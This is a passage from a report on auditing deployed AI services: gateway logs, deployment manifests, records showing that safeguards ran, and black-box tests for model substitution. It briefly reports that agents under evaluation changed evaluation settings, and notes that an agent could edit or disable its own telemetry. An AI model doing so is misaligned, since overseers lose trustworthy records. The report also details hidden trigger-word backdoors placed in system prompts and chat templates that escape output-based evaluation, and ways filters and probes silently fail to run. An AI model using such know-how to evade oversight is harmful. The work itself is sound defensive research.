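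Envoy generates the request identifier and ignores any identifier that the client sends. The system sometimes delivers the same record twice and uses the identifier to remove the copies. If clients could choose their own identifiers, one could reuse an old identifier for a new request, causing the system to discard the new record as a duplicate.

An evaluator also needs to know which records are likely to be missing. Besides its problem with early disconnections, PayPal's first design lost records when the queue was full, when retries ran out and when a machine shut down. These losses would not have been random, because queues fill up when traffic is heavy, which is also when a service like the clinic's would switch to its second provider. The access log that replaced the queue can still lose entries, but Sasidharan and colleagues say the loss is limited. A proxy crash loses at most the last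 few seconds of entries, and a machine failure can lose a few seconds of entries that the machine hasn't yet sent on. PayPal ran the two designs side by side for a while to compare their records.

Envoy silently drops data from an outside service unless its configuration allows that data by name. In one case this setting was missing, so the records were written but mostly useless, with every column that the control service should have filled left empty. Only an end-to-end test against a real copy of Envoy revealed the problem. Evaluators could similarly send a few requests whose model, settings and approximate token counts they already know, and check that the records contain the right values.

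The gateway returns the same "not found" error whether a caller asks for a model that doesn't exist or one they aren't allowed to use, so that callers can't discover hidden models. It records the actual reason in PayPal's logs. The caller's own telemetry would contain only the error, so an evaluator would need the gateway's record to learn that a policy had blocked the request.

PayPal can't observe what happens inside a vendor's service. For proprietary models such as Claude and Gemini, it uses a global endpoint on Google's cloud where it can, to avoid depending on any single region. For those requests, the server group in the record probably identifies the endpoint, which could send them to machines in many places. PayPal runs open-weight models on its own machines, so it could add the missing replica and chip fields to the records for those models itself.

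Recording all this adds little delay. In a benchmark with a simulated model, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds before the response began, and 11 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. These figures include the time to authenticate, route and rewrite the request. Assembling the extra log fields requires no additional network calls.

### How DIB-Bench compares manifests

None of these records would show that someone had rewritten the clinic's system prompt, but a manifest could. Su and colleagues, whose argument about test scores appeared at the start, built a benchmark called DIB-Bench to measure how much a manifest adds. DIB stands for *deployment-integrity blindness*, their term for an evaluation passing a system whose components no longer match the declared ones.

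DIB-Bench divides a deployment into six components: the model with its tokenizer, the system prompt, the tools, the retrieval system that searches documents, the runtime software, and the processing applied to the output. The *declared* manifest lists the hash each component should have, and the *observed* manifest lists the hash each component has on the running system. The check compares the six pairs and passes only if all of them match. In one example, the declared hash of the system prompt begins c23ca1 and the observed hash begins f957c9, while the other five pairs are identical. The mismatch shows that the prompt changed, but not what the new prompt contains.

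To compare this check with ordinary evaluation, Su and colleagues ran a clean system and six tampered ones, each with one component changed. Every system answered the same 120 invented tasks, including factual questions, decisions about what a policy allows, choices between tools and attempts to extract a secret. Repeating this with three pairs of models and three random seeds gave 7 × 120 × 9 = 7,560 answers. Several evaluators graded the answers: sets of fixed rules, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, and GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The table gives the percentage of answers that three of them accepted, using the standard version of the rules.

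| Component changed | What the change did | Fixed rules | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean system | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Model and tokenizer | Replaced the declared model with another | 95.2 | 92.9 | 98.6 |
| System prompt | Added an unauthorised instruction | 95.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Tools | Made a restricted tool appear safe | 92.7 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Retrieval | Added overriding text to the search policy or documents | 89.0 | 87.7 | 94.6 |
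| Runtime software | Changed the description of the software | 97.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Output processing | Altered the text after the model wrote it | 61.9 | 62.3 | 77.4 |
| Average of the six changes | | 88.6 | 89.3 | 94.1 |

The hash check passed every clean system and failed every tampered one. This was nearly guaranteed because each change affected a component the manifest covered. The results about the graders are more informative.

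Su and colleagues conclude that stronger evaluators are worse at detecting tampering, because a capable judge is better at recognising that a tampered system's answer is still correct. The evidence for this trend is thin because it rests on one judge, GPT-5-nano, a small model run with minimal reasoning effort. GPT-5-nano also accepted more of the clean answers than the fixed rules did. The gap between its clean and tampered acceptance rates was 5.6 points, compared with 9.0 for the rules and 10.6 for Qwen3-8B, so Qwen3-8B separated the two slightly better than the rules despite being the stronger grader. Accepting a tampered system's answer isn't always a mistake either. Changing the runtime description barely affected acceptance, probably because the answers hardly changed.

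The results show that better grading of individual answers does not replace checking which system produced them. When Su and colleagues asked GPT-5-nano to look for signs that a system had departed from its policy, it flagged 54.0% of the clean answers and 52.6% of those from the system with the altered prompt. A stricter set of rules cut the average acceptance of tampered answers to 73.1% but also rejected 14.6% of clean ones. In one pair of models, the substitute scored 100% and the declared model 92.8%, so a rising score can also be a sign that the system has changed.

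The graders did better on tasks that tested the altered behaviour. Under the fixed rules, acceptance of the system with altered output processing fell to zero on tasks about secrets, and acceptance of the system with altered tools fell to 64% on tasks that required choosing a tool. The clean and tampered systems performed almost the same on public benchmarks that didn't test the altered behaviour. On a set of school mathematics problems, for example, the clean system got 27.7% right and the tampered ones 27.6%.

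### The limit on what outputs can reveal

Su and colleagues also prove a limit on every evaluator that looks only at outputs. It uses the *total variation distance* between two systems' answers to the same question, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of answers. If the original system answers "yes" 90% of the time and the altered one 85% of the time, and both otherwise answer "no", the distance is 0.05. The distance is 0 for systems with identical behaviour and 1 for systems that never give the same answer. The *output shift*, written ε, is the average distance over the questions an evaluator might ask.

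Suppose the evaluator draws *N* questions at random, sees one answer to each, and decides whether the system has changed. The quality of the test is its *advantage*, the probability that it raises an alarm about an altered system minus the probability that it raises one about the original. The theorem states that

advantage ≤ Nε

This is because we can pair the two systems' answers so that they agree as often as possible. They then disagree on a random question with probability ε, so the chance of any disagreement in *N* questions is at most Nε. If they never disagree, the evaluator sees the same answers from both systems and must reach the same verdict. This holds however the evaluator uses the answers.

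Suppose the rewritten system prompt changes the summary of one message in 1,000, and each system always gives the same summary for the same message. Then ε is the share of summaries that change, or 0.001, and the advantage from the clinic's 400 test messages is at most 400 × 0.001 = 0.4. An evaluator whose test raises a false alarm for 5% of unchanged services can therefore detect the change at most 45% of the time. The exact limit is a little lower, because the chance that 400 messages include at least one affected summary is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 2,995 messages.

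This is a favourable case for the evaluator, who could compare each new summary with the old one and treat any difference as proof. Real services often vary from one run to the next, as the last section showed, so a single different summary proves little. The second half of the theorem gives a number of questions that is always enough. For a probability of error no greater than δ, it is

N = (2 / ε²) × ln(2 / δ)

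With δ = 0.05, detecting a change that shifts 5% of answers takes 2,952 questions, and detecting one that shifts 0.1% takes about 7.4 million. Even these figures assume that the evaluator knows which kind of answer to count and how often each system gives it, which is rarely true when a change is unannounced.

If ε = 0, the advantage is zero for any number of questions. But the output shift is an average over the questions the evaluator might ask, so a system can have an ε of 0 on a test and still behave very differently for its users. Su and colleagues demonstrated this by adding an instruction to the system prompt that took effect only when a particular word appeared in the user's message. With this prompt, a 7-billion-weight model made the same decision as the clean system on every ordinary task, and both gave harmful answers 13.3% of the time. On 58 tasks containing the word, 81.0% of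 the altered system's answers were harmful. The altered system failed the hash check at once because its prompt had changed.

Su and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models. An 8-billion-weight model from a different family gave harmful answers to 48.3% of the tasks with the word, and a 14-billion-weight model did so for 100%. They take this to mean that more capable models follow a hidden instruction more reliably, but three models from two families are too few to establish much of a trend. For all three, the decisions on ordinary tasks matched the clean system's at least 96.6% of the time, so ε was close to 0 but perhaps not exactly 0 in every case.

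A hidden instruction in the clinic's system might apply only to messages that mention one particular drug. If one patient message in 2,000 did so, a random sample of 400 messages would have an 82% chance of containing none, and the evaluator would need about 2,000 messages on average to find the first. But the theorem assumes random questions, and an evaluator who suspected that drug names mattered could try a few hundred of them in an afternoon. A later section covers how to choose questions that expose a particular change.

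### Which components a manifest covers

A hash check can detect changes only to components listed in the manifest. Su and colleagues tested this by changing parts of the system that their manifest omitted. When they raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7, a third of the outputs changed. When they added an instruction to the *chat template*, the text that the serving software wraps around each message to mark who wrote it, 77.5% of the outputs changed. The hash check passed every time in both tests. When they repeated the tests on other models, between 15.8% and 100% of outputs changed, and the check still passed.

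An attacker could use the same gap on purpose. Su and colleagues moved their hidden instruction from the system prompt to the chat template, and the altered system's manifest matched the clean one's. The altered system behaved like the clean one on ordinary tasks but gave harmful answers to 86.2% of the tasks containing the trigger word.

The check also fails systems whose behavior has not changed. Rewording the system prompt without changing its meaning produced a mismatch every time, as did a minor update to a software package, although every decision on the test tasks stayed the same. A company that updates its packages weekly would get a mismatch every week, and its staff might soon start ignoring the mismatches. With a separate hash for each component, the clinic could accept routine changes to the runtime software and have a person review any change to the system prompt.

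Su and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a *deployment-identity descriptor* next to their scores. For each of the six components, it gives a hash or version and notes whether that value rests on the provider's declaration alone, a signed record of how the software was built, or hardware attestation. Evaluators would also list the components they hashed and the behaviours they tested, and treat a mismatch as a change to review, which may turn out to be harmless.

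The model's entry in the descriptor includes a hash of the chat template, which closes the gap that the hidden instruction exploited. The descriptor has no entry for the temperature, which changed a third of the outputs. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the temperature a caller requests, so an evaluator with both kinds of record could spot a change in the caller's setting. Neither has an entry for cache precision or chip type. The model's entry would distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original only if the provider gives each build its own revision identifier, and the measurements of refusals in the last section suggest that providers should.

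The evaluator also has to know which manifest applies to each answer, because the clinic's two providers run different builds and each build needs its own manifest. Neither OpenTelemetry's 50 fields nor PayPal's usage record includes a manifest identifier. Without one, manifests could miss a routing fault like Anthropic's in 2025, because each type of server could match its own manifest even while requests were going to the wrong type.

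### Who writes the record

A dishonest provider can defeat the hash check by copying the declared hashes into the observed manifest. Su and colleagues didn't test an attacker who can forge the manifest, and they describe the hashes as software-level evidence without hardware guarantees. Outsiders can't easily catch the forgery, because they can't compute the hash of secret weights, and even when the weights are public, a matching hash doesn't prove that the provider loaded that file. Hardware attestation, the subject of a later section, is meant to close this gap.

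Self-reported manifests are still worth having because many changes are not fraudulent. The incidents in the last section came from bugs and from companies' product decisions. An honest provider with a manifest is more likely to notice such changes and be able to prove when they began. The hashes also take little work to produce, so evaluators could ask for them now, long before most providers offer attestation.

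DIB-Bench used models of 1.5 to 20 billion weights, mostly on invented tasks. The acceptance rates could be quite different, in either direction, for far more capable services such as Claude or GPT-6.2. The theorem doesn't depend on model size, and a manifest that leaves out the chat template won't show a change to it on a system of any size.

The system being evaluated could also create false records, at least if it is an *agent*, a model that can run commands and use tools. According to OpenAI, agents under evaluation changed evaluation settings on the company's computers in July 2026. Evaluators therefore need to keep the record where the system they are testing can't reach it.

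OpenTelemetry's client spans usually come from the application that calls the model. If that application is an agent with access to its own files, it may be able to edit the telemetry or switch it off. It may also be able to alter an observed manifest if it controls the machine that runs the hashing program. Recording from a proxy on a separate machine, such as PayPal's gateway, is safer, though PayPal's own administrators could presumably still alter the log.

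## Records showing that a protection ran

The clinic's record has two entries about safeguards, "output filter 5.2" and "completed, no match". A manifest could support the version number, because a provider can hash a filter and its settings like any other component, but the manifest can't show that the filter ran on a particular summary.

Companies can label emails as confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot Chat, Microsoft's assistant, from processing them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that Copilot used labelled emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders anyway. Microsoft blamed a code error in an advisory of 3 February 2026, about two weeks after customers first reported the problem. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Microsoft has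 since deployed a fix. Until then, anyone who checked the settings would have found the policy switched on and the labels in place, even though Copilot was not following the policy for those emails.

A setting can also cover less than its name suggests. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes how to use Model Armor, the filtering service from the first section, with Google's models. As Promptfoo warns, the platform may skip the filter, which can happen when Model Armor isn't available in the region that handles the request, can't be reached, or has an internal error. The integration can't screen prompts that contain PDFs or other files. By default, project-wide protection inspects messages without blocking any, and a single request can override the project-wide settings by naming its own filter template. A configuration file could list the filter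 as enabled in all these cases. The result for each request is better evidence because Google Cloud's format records whether each filter executed or was skipped.

### How a fast engine can skip a check

Some safeguards work inside the model. A *probe*, for example, is a small classifier that reads the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes between layers, and estimates whether the model is writing something harmful. Probes cost much less than a separate filter model, but they depend on the serving engine, and three common optimisations can interfere with them:

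- In continuous batching, each request's activations occupy one row of a shared table. The engine gives the row to a new request when the old one finishes, so a check that keeps its notes by row can mix up two users.
- The engine computes no new activations for the part of a prompt that it takes from a prefix cache, so a probe has nothing to read there.
- In compiled execution, the engine records a sequence of chip operations and replays it without running the surrounding Python code. A check written in Python may never run during a replay.

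None of these failures produces an error message. Zhang and colleagues designed Language Model Security Modules (LMSM) to make them visible. The operator installs one or more detectors and a policy. The policy specifies what evidence is required, when to evaluate it, and what to do with a request that ends before the evaluation.

When the engine starts, LMSM first checks that it can capture each activation the policy needs, at the right place and in the right size, that each capture ran during startup, and that it supports the engine's configuration. If any check fails, LMSM doesn't start and reports the reason. It did this for all 11 unsupported configurations that Zhang and colleagues tried. LMSM doesn't yet support models split across chips, so it wouldn't start on the clinic's replica at provider B, which divides the model over eight chips.

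While the model generates text, LMSM keeps an execution record for each request. The operation that captures activations also writes the current step number, and the evaluation compares that number with the one it expects. If the capture didn't run, the number is out of date. The record shows whether an observation arrived for every position the policy must observe, and whether each evaluation ran when the request reached it. It counts these events without storing the activations or any text.

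When the request finishes, LMSM assigns it one of three outcomes. The outcome is *execution failed* if an observation is missing or an evaluation that was due didn't run, *not reached* if the answer ended before an evaluation point, and *completed* otherwise. One of the policies evaluates once, after the 64th token. The clinic's 240-token summary would reach that point, but a 40-token summary of a request for a repeat prescription would not.

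Only a completed evaluation can count as permission, because a "no match" result from a check that didn't examine the text gives no information about it. Treating failures as permission would also help attackers, who can change how the engine batches requests by varying their number and length. LMSM therefore holds the whole response until generation ends and replaces it with a fixed refusal if execution failed. For requests that never reached their evaluation, the operator chooses in advance whether to refuse them or release the responses with a record of the missed check. An operator who chooses release accepts a known gap, but an evaluator can count the missed checks.

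Zhang and colleagues removed the captures from 384 requests and one observation from each of another 32, and the service returned its fixed refusal to all 416. In another test, they kept the detectors and rules but stored each request's evidence by batch row instead of by request, and stopped clearing it when a new request arrived. Under a policy that evaluates after every token, 904 of 1,704 decisions changed, and the service released 878 responses to harmful prompts that it had previously refused. Not all 878 would have been harmful, since the model with no policy gave harmful answers to only 39.4% of prompts from the same benchmark. But with evidence stored this way, ordinary batching disabled most of the protection, with no attack and no change to the detector. The policy that evaluates at token 64, which checks its execution record, refused the affected requests.

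This protection slows the service only slightly. With the engine's default optimisations on, LMSM kept at least 96% of normal throughput, compared with 17% to 85% for the other ways of connecting such checks that Zhang and colleagues measured. Operators have a strong reason to switch off a check that halves a service's speed, so the slowdown affects how often an evaluator will find one running.

### A check that runs can still be wrong

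An execution record can't show how well a policy recognises harmful answers. With the token-64 policy on a model of 4 billion weights, the share of harmful prompts that produced a harmful answer fell from 39.4% to 3.3%, according to one automatic judge. False refusals of safe prompts rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. On a subset of the harmful prompts that Zhang and colleagues hadn't used in development, a different judge found a fall from 50.1% to 8.4%. Both judges found that some harmful answers got through, and the record for any of them can read "completed, no match".

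A record that a protection ran is also stronger evidence for some subjects than for others. One rule for chemical and biological harm, on another small model, reduced successful attacks in its category only from 46.3% to 25.9%. A rule for cybercrime on the first model reduced them from 46.5% to 1.0%, yet both rules would produce the same log entry. The decisions aren't always repeatable either. When Zhang and colleagues submitted each prompt twice under ordinary batching, the copies received different decisions in 0.8% to 6.3% of pairs. With batch-invariant kernels, the decisions always matched. Zhang and colleagues didn't test attacks tailored to a particular detector, but they note that earlier research has shown such attacks can work.

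*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that keeps Uber's AI agents to their intended tasks by checking each request and response. For every interaction, the filter records its decision, the agent, whether it checked the request or the response, the policy version, the time taken and the final outcome. The routine metrics contain no prompts or responses. Pal and colleagues warn that the rates of allowed and blocked messages are not error rates. Someone has to label a sample of messages independently to find out how often the filter is wrong.

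The policy version is one of the most useful fields to record. On a benchmark of labelled messages, the filter wrongly approved 25.0% of those it should have blocked when it had only a general description of each agent. After Pal and colleagues gave the same model a refined list of permitted tasks, that fell to 4.7%. The filter ran on every message in both cases, so a log showing only that it ran would not distinguish them. Uber's service also rejects the 2.1% of prompts that exceed a length limit before the filter model reads them. If a log recorded these simply as "blocked", they would look the same as prompts the model had read and rejected.

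### Checking that requests stay out of each other's memory

Keeping requests separate is itself a protection, and it can fail in the engine's memory as well as in a detector's notes. Engines divide the KV cache into fixed-size blocks, assign blocks to requests through a table, and reuse them constantly. If the table is wrong, a request can read or overwrite another user's data without leaving the cache's memory area, so general-purpose memory checkers miss the error. *KVGUARD* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for finding these errors.

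For each block, KVGuard keeps a small separate entry that lists which requests may read or write the block and which of its slots contain data written since the engine last assigned it. It compares the engine's behaviour with these entries at five points:

| When KVGuard checks | Example of an error it catches |
|---|---|
| The engine assigns, shares or frees a block | It frees a block that another request is still using |
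| The engine builds a request's table of blocks | The table still lists a block the request has given up |
| The engine copies the table to the chip | The copy differs from the original |
| The chip looks up a block | The lookup goes beyond the request's own entries |
| The chip reads or writes a slot | It reads a slot nobody has filled, or writes to a shared block |

In one real bug, the engine freed a block that held the stored results for a prompt beginning "It is" while the prefix cache still pointed to that block. The next request overwrote the block with results for "I see". The engine then used those results for any later prompt beginning "It is".

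KVGuard detected all 29 known bugs that Cheong and colleagues collected from the histories of vLLM and SGLang, a similar engine. It also found eight new bugs and raised no false alarms. Most of the known bugs showed no symptom when reproduced, so comparing answers would often have missed them. The tool doesn't cover errors in the fingerprints that decide which prompts share cached results, or in the scaling factors for quantized numbers. Outside tests would have to check whether customers can detect each other's cached prompts.

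KVGuard's checks added 3.0% to the time per token in vLLM and 7.4% in SGLang on a model with 14 billion weights. On a model with about 1 billion, generation took up to 3.7 times as long with ordinary prompts and nearly 11 times as long with long ones. Cheong and colleagues recommend KVGuard for testing before release and after incidents, and for a small sample of machines in production. An evaluator therefore shouldn't expect a KVGuard result for every request, but a provider could report which engine build passed and with which settings. The settings matter because many of the bugs appeared only when particular optimisations were on together.

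### From a decision to its effect

Suppose that the clinic's filter does run and finds a summary it should block. Several things still have to happen before the patient's doctor is protected from it. The filter's instruction has to reach the gateway, the gateway has to discard the summary, and the clinic's software has to show the refusal. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, proposes a record format that keeps these stages apart:

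| Record | What it reports in the clinic's case |
|---|---|
| Decision | The filter chose to block the summary, under a named policy |
| Control | The filter sent the instruction, or the gateway received it |
| Execution | The gateway discarded the summary, failed to, or held back the action |
| Effect | Someone observed what the clinic's software then displayed |

Each stage needs its own evidence. A report from the filter's operator that it sent the instruction doesn't establish that the gateway received it. The control and execution records each contain a hash of the action, so a verifier can compare the action the filter authorised with the one the gateway carried out. An effect record also notes whether the observer was independent of whoever carried out the action. In the Copilot case, the policy was right but the software didn't apply it to two folders, so a log that recorded only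 policies would have looked normal.

A program then compares the records and marks each check *satisfied*, *failure*, *missing*, *not evaluated* or *indeterminate*. *Missing* means that nobody supplied the evidence, *not evaluated* that an earlier problem prevented the comparison, and *indeterminate* that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. One failure makes the whole result a failure. If no check fails but at least one is missing, not evaluated or indeterminate, the whole result is *incomplete*. If the gateway never reports discarding the summary, AIREP treats the execution record as missing, and this result doesn't show whether the gateway discarded the summary.

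AIREP is still experimental. Other programmers have independently written software that produces its records and software that verifies them, but for different versions of AIREP, so nobody has yet shown the two working together. Abak also hasn't measured how much delay or storage the records would add to a busy service.

### Why the record has to be stored first

A record can also be lost after a check has run correctly. If a service releases an answer and leaves the logging to a background task, a crash before that task finishes can destroy the only evidence about an answer the user already has. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) argues that no queue or signature can remove this gap. If the record must survive a crash, the service has to finish storing it before releasing the answer.

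"Storing" data here means getting them onto the storage device. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually keeps the data in memory for a while, where a power failure can erase them. A *synchronisation* call makes the program wait until the system reports that the data are on the device. Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, checks each request against a simple policy and returns a signed receipt with a field called "durable". In buffered mode the field is false. In the two synchronised modes, the prototype sets it to true and returns the receipt only after the call succeeds.

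Beshane measured the cost on a desktop-class Apple chip, with four threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

| Mode | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Signed record, buffered | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Signed record, synchronised | 16.0 ms | about 242 |

A median wait of 16 ms is short next to the seconds a language model often takes to write an answer. The limit of about 242 requests per second, or roughly 21 million a day, matters more. Extra threads don't raise it, because the prototype stores records one at a time to keep them in order. With eight threads, the median wait doubled to 32 ms. Databases often increase throughput by saving many records with one synchronisation call. The prototype doesn't do this, so a production system could probably be much faster.

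The strict order helps an evaluator detect lost records. The prototype numbers records in sequence and stops if a write fails, because continuing would leave a gap. After a restart, it rejects a log with a missing number. If a request is retried, it returns the original decision instead of adding a second record. However, the policy in the tests was a single text-matching rule, and whoever controls the signing key could still leave out requests or keep two versions of the log.

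LMSM and Beshane's receipts would fit together well, since LMSM already holds each answer until its checks finish. Services that show an answer word by word are harder to protect this way, because they can hold back each word until the checks covering it finish but can't withdraw words a user has already read.

### Fields for a protection record

The clinic's two entries would need to grow into something like this:

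| Field | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Request identifier and sequence number | Set by the gateway |
| Safeguard, policy version and hash | Output filter 5.2, with the hash of its rules |
| Place and mode | Input or output; inspect only or block |
| Coverage | Tokens or files examined, out of the total |
| Execution outcome | Completed, not reached, skipped, failed, rejected unread, unknown |
| Verdict | Match, no match, or none if the check didn't complete |
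| Action, and who reported it | Released, blocked, replaced, unknown |
| Stored before release | Yes, no, unknown |

None of these fields requires any message text. LMSM also stores the detector's exact score whenever it refuses an answer. The score helps an operator adjust the rules, but an evaluator rarely needs it, and it can reveal something about the message.

When a check's outcome isn't known, the record should contain an explicit "unknown", because a blank could mean that the check didn't run, that it ran and found nothing, or that the provider's software is too old to report the outcome. The gateway can enter "unknown" whenever a provider sends no outcome. Software that reads the records should not treat "unknown" as "no match".

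Suppose the filter completed on 372 of the evaluator's 400 test messages, 16 answers were too short to reach the check, the check failed on four, and the outcome is unknown for eight. The evaluator can report that the filter completed on between 93% and 95% of the messages. But if provider B handled all eight messages with unknown outcomes, the outcome is unknown for one in seven of its 56 test messages. Provider B handles 58% of the patients' messages, so the same rate would leave the outcome unknown for about 8% of patients' messages, compared with 2% of test messages.

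## Testing a service from outside with the evaluator's own prompts

The evaluator can learn something about provider B without its records by writing prompts, sending them as an ordinary customer, and measuring the text, timing and token counts that come back. These data belong to the evaluator, and the test uses no patient's messages and doesn't need the provider's agreement. But the evaluator has to infer what happened inside the service from these measurements.

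### Checking which model answers

A provider can save money by answering some requests with a smaller or more heavily rounded model than the one it bills for. If the advertised model has public weights, an evaluator can run a genuine copy and compare its answers with the service's. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample problem, which means using a statistical test to judge whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a difference when the models differ.

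Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried six checks, mostly on models and their 8-bit copies:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | It often names its family and developer, but gives its size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time |
| Train a classifier on writing style | About 50% accuracy, the same as guessing |
| Compare benchmark scores | Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a knowledge test and its 8-bit copy 77.8% |
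| Compare the exact text at temperature 0 | Outputs from various services never fully matched a local copy's across 100 prompts |
| Run a two-sample test on the text | No better than chance when 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit copy |
| Compare the probabilities the model gave each token | The strongest signal, but 4 of 11 providers returned none in March 2025 |

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes a more sensitive test that needs only text from the service. For each prompt, the evaluator collects one answer from the service and 100 from the genuine model. The genuine model then ranks all possible tokens at each position in an answer, from most to least probable. The answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear, so an answer with many improbable tokens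 scores high. The evaluator then calculates *r*, the share of the 100 genuine answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.

If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the genuine ones. Over many prompts, the values of *r* should then spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from an even spread. With *n* prompts and the values of *r* sorted from smallest to largest, it is

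ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

where the sum runs from i = 1 to n. The fractions are evenly spaced points, which for four prompts are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Values of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 lie close to them and give ω² = 0.02. Values of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61, because the service's answers are consistently more surprising than the genuine ones. The test raises an alarm if the genuine model would produce so large a value less than 5% of the time.

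Each test used 100 prompts, requiring 100 paid requests and 10,000 local answers of at most 30 tokens. Zhu and colleagues mixed a substitute's answers with the genuine model's at rates from 0 to 100% and averaged the test's power over those rates. A test that cannot detect substitution scores about 0.05, its false alarm rate.

| What the provider secretly runs | Average power |
|---|---|
| A 4-bit copy | 0.39 to 0.64 |
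| An 8-bit copy | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| The genuine model with a hidden instruction to ignore its safety training | 0.86 to 0.90 |

When Zhu and colleagues retrained models on 500 examples, the test also detected the change within the first pass through those examples. It mostly missed the 8-bit copies, because their answers differ too little to detect with 100 prompts. Su and colleagues proved that any test based only on outputs has this limit. Provider B runs an 8-bit version, so an evaluator who expected 16 bits would probably not notice.

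A test can detect that two models differ without identifying the cause. When Zhu and colleagues tested five commercial deployments, the older two-sample test flagged one at Hugging Face every time. The service was dropping a space at the start of each answer, and once the researchers restored it, the test's power fell to 0.21. Their own test had a power of 0.19 even before the space was restored. It flagged a small Llama model at two other providers, Nebius and Novita, with a power of 0.96 or more, but the results didn't identify whether the cause was rounding, different settings or another model.

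### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers change the answers by choosing their own temperature, penalising repetition or adding a default system prompt, usually without documenting it. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the uniformity test and a version of the two-sample test to tolerate a range of such settings. With 200 requests, both tests then had zero power against a provider that replaced 10% of its answers.

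Their alternative scores how surprising each answer is to the genuine model:

z = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The settings an honest provider might choose tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the method finds the single temperature at which the scores balance out around zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the provider has substituted another model, a few answers will have unusually high scores at any temperature. For short answers from one of the two models tested, the method flags the service when more than 7 answers in 200 score above 3.

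On 26 ordinary endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the audit had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one chip.

The test is weak at detecting substitution by a closely related model. When a provider used the previous release of the same model for 10% of short answers, the test detected it 33% to 42% of the time. For one deployment of that older release, with long answers, the power never exceeded 0.07 at any number of requests tried. In 79% to 99% of audits, the method also flagged an honest provider whose endpoint adds its own system prompt. An evaluator who gets an alarm should therefore read the provider's documentation before making an accusation.

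Given these rates, the clinic's evaluator has reason to test each provider separately. The gateway sent 14% of the test messages to provider B. If B were answering everything with another model, a test through the gateway would show substitution in only 14% of responses, while a test pinned to B would show it in all of them. Anthropic's 2025 routing error was at first far too rare for such a test to reveal.

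The choice of prompts also matters. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested replacing a very small 16-bit model with a 4-bit copy. On prompts that allow many different answers, 42% of the copy's answers stood out, against about 5% by chance. If the copy produces a tenth of the answers, the evaluator needs about 72 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that stands out because of the copy, by the same reasoning as for a routing fault. On prompts with little room for variation, only 6% stood out, which is too close to chance to be useful. A prompt that exposes rounding in one model may not work on another.

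### Providers that recognise a test

All these tests assume that the service treats the evaluator like any other customer. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could violate this assumption by comparing incoming prompts with known benchmark questions, sending matches to the genuine model, and answering everything else with a cheaper one. A test with recognisable prompts would then find nothing wrong, however good its statistics were.

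Evaluators usually try to avoid detection by making test traffic look like ordinary use. Zhu and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and sent each one only once. The two-sample test in their comparison sent every prompt ten times, a pattern that a provider could easily spot. Mei and colleagues also ran tests with the providers' default settings and answers of up to 400 tokens, because few real users ask for exactly 30 tokens and such requests could reveal a test.

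These precautions make a test harder to recognize, but not impossible. WildChat is public, so a provider could match its prompts as easily as those of a benchmark. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their method against a provider that knows it and uses the genuine model wherever a substitute would stand out. A new account that sends 100 unrelated questions in an hour may also reveal the test.

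The clinic's evaluator is in a better position than most because invented patient messages, sent through the clinic's own account on an ordinary morning, would be hard to tell from real ones. A provider could still reserve the genuine model for that account. The clinic's patients would then be served properly, but the evaluator's published result wouldn't apply to other customers.

### How far endpoints for one model differ

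*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) continuously monitors 78 endpoints from 33 providers. It defines an *endpoint* as one offer of a model, with its own provider, product version, precision, decoding method and region. Every five minutes, it sends short prompts from the United States, Europe and Singapore. For each prompt, it stores the request time, the wait for the first part of the answer, the gaps between tokens, the total time, the number of output tokens, the status code and a hash of the response. It also runs a small set of test questions daily and a full set weekly.

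This is a good model for a content-free record, but the hash has limited use. Equal hashes show that two answers are identical, but ordinary batching could make the hashes differ.

For a closer comparison, Gao and colleagues calculate a fidelity score from 1,024 fixed prompts. It compares the probabilities of an endpoint's output tokens with those of a reference endpoint, and 100 means that they match. Nineteen endpoints served gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI:

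| Measurement | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Output speed (tokens per second) | 248 | 2,988 |
| Median wait for the first token | 0.18 s | 0.36 s |
| Price per million tokens | $0.20 | $0.65 |
| Length of prompt it handles reliably (tokens) | 90,000 | 130,000 |
| Overall quality score | 73.8 | 78.6 |
| Score on a mathematics competition, AIME 2025 | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| Fidelity | 91.8 | 100.0 |

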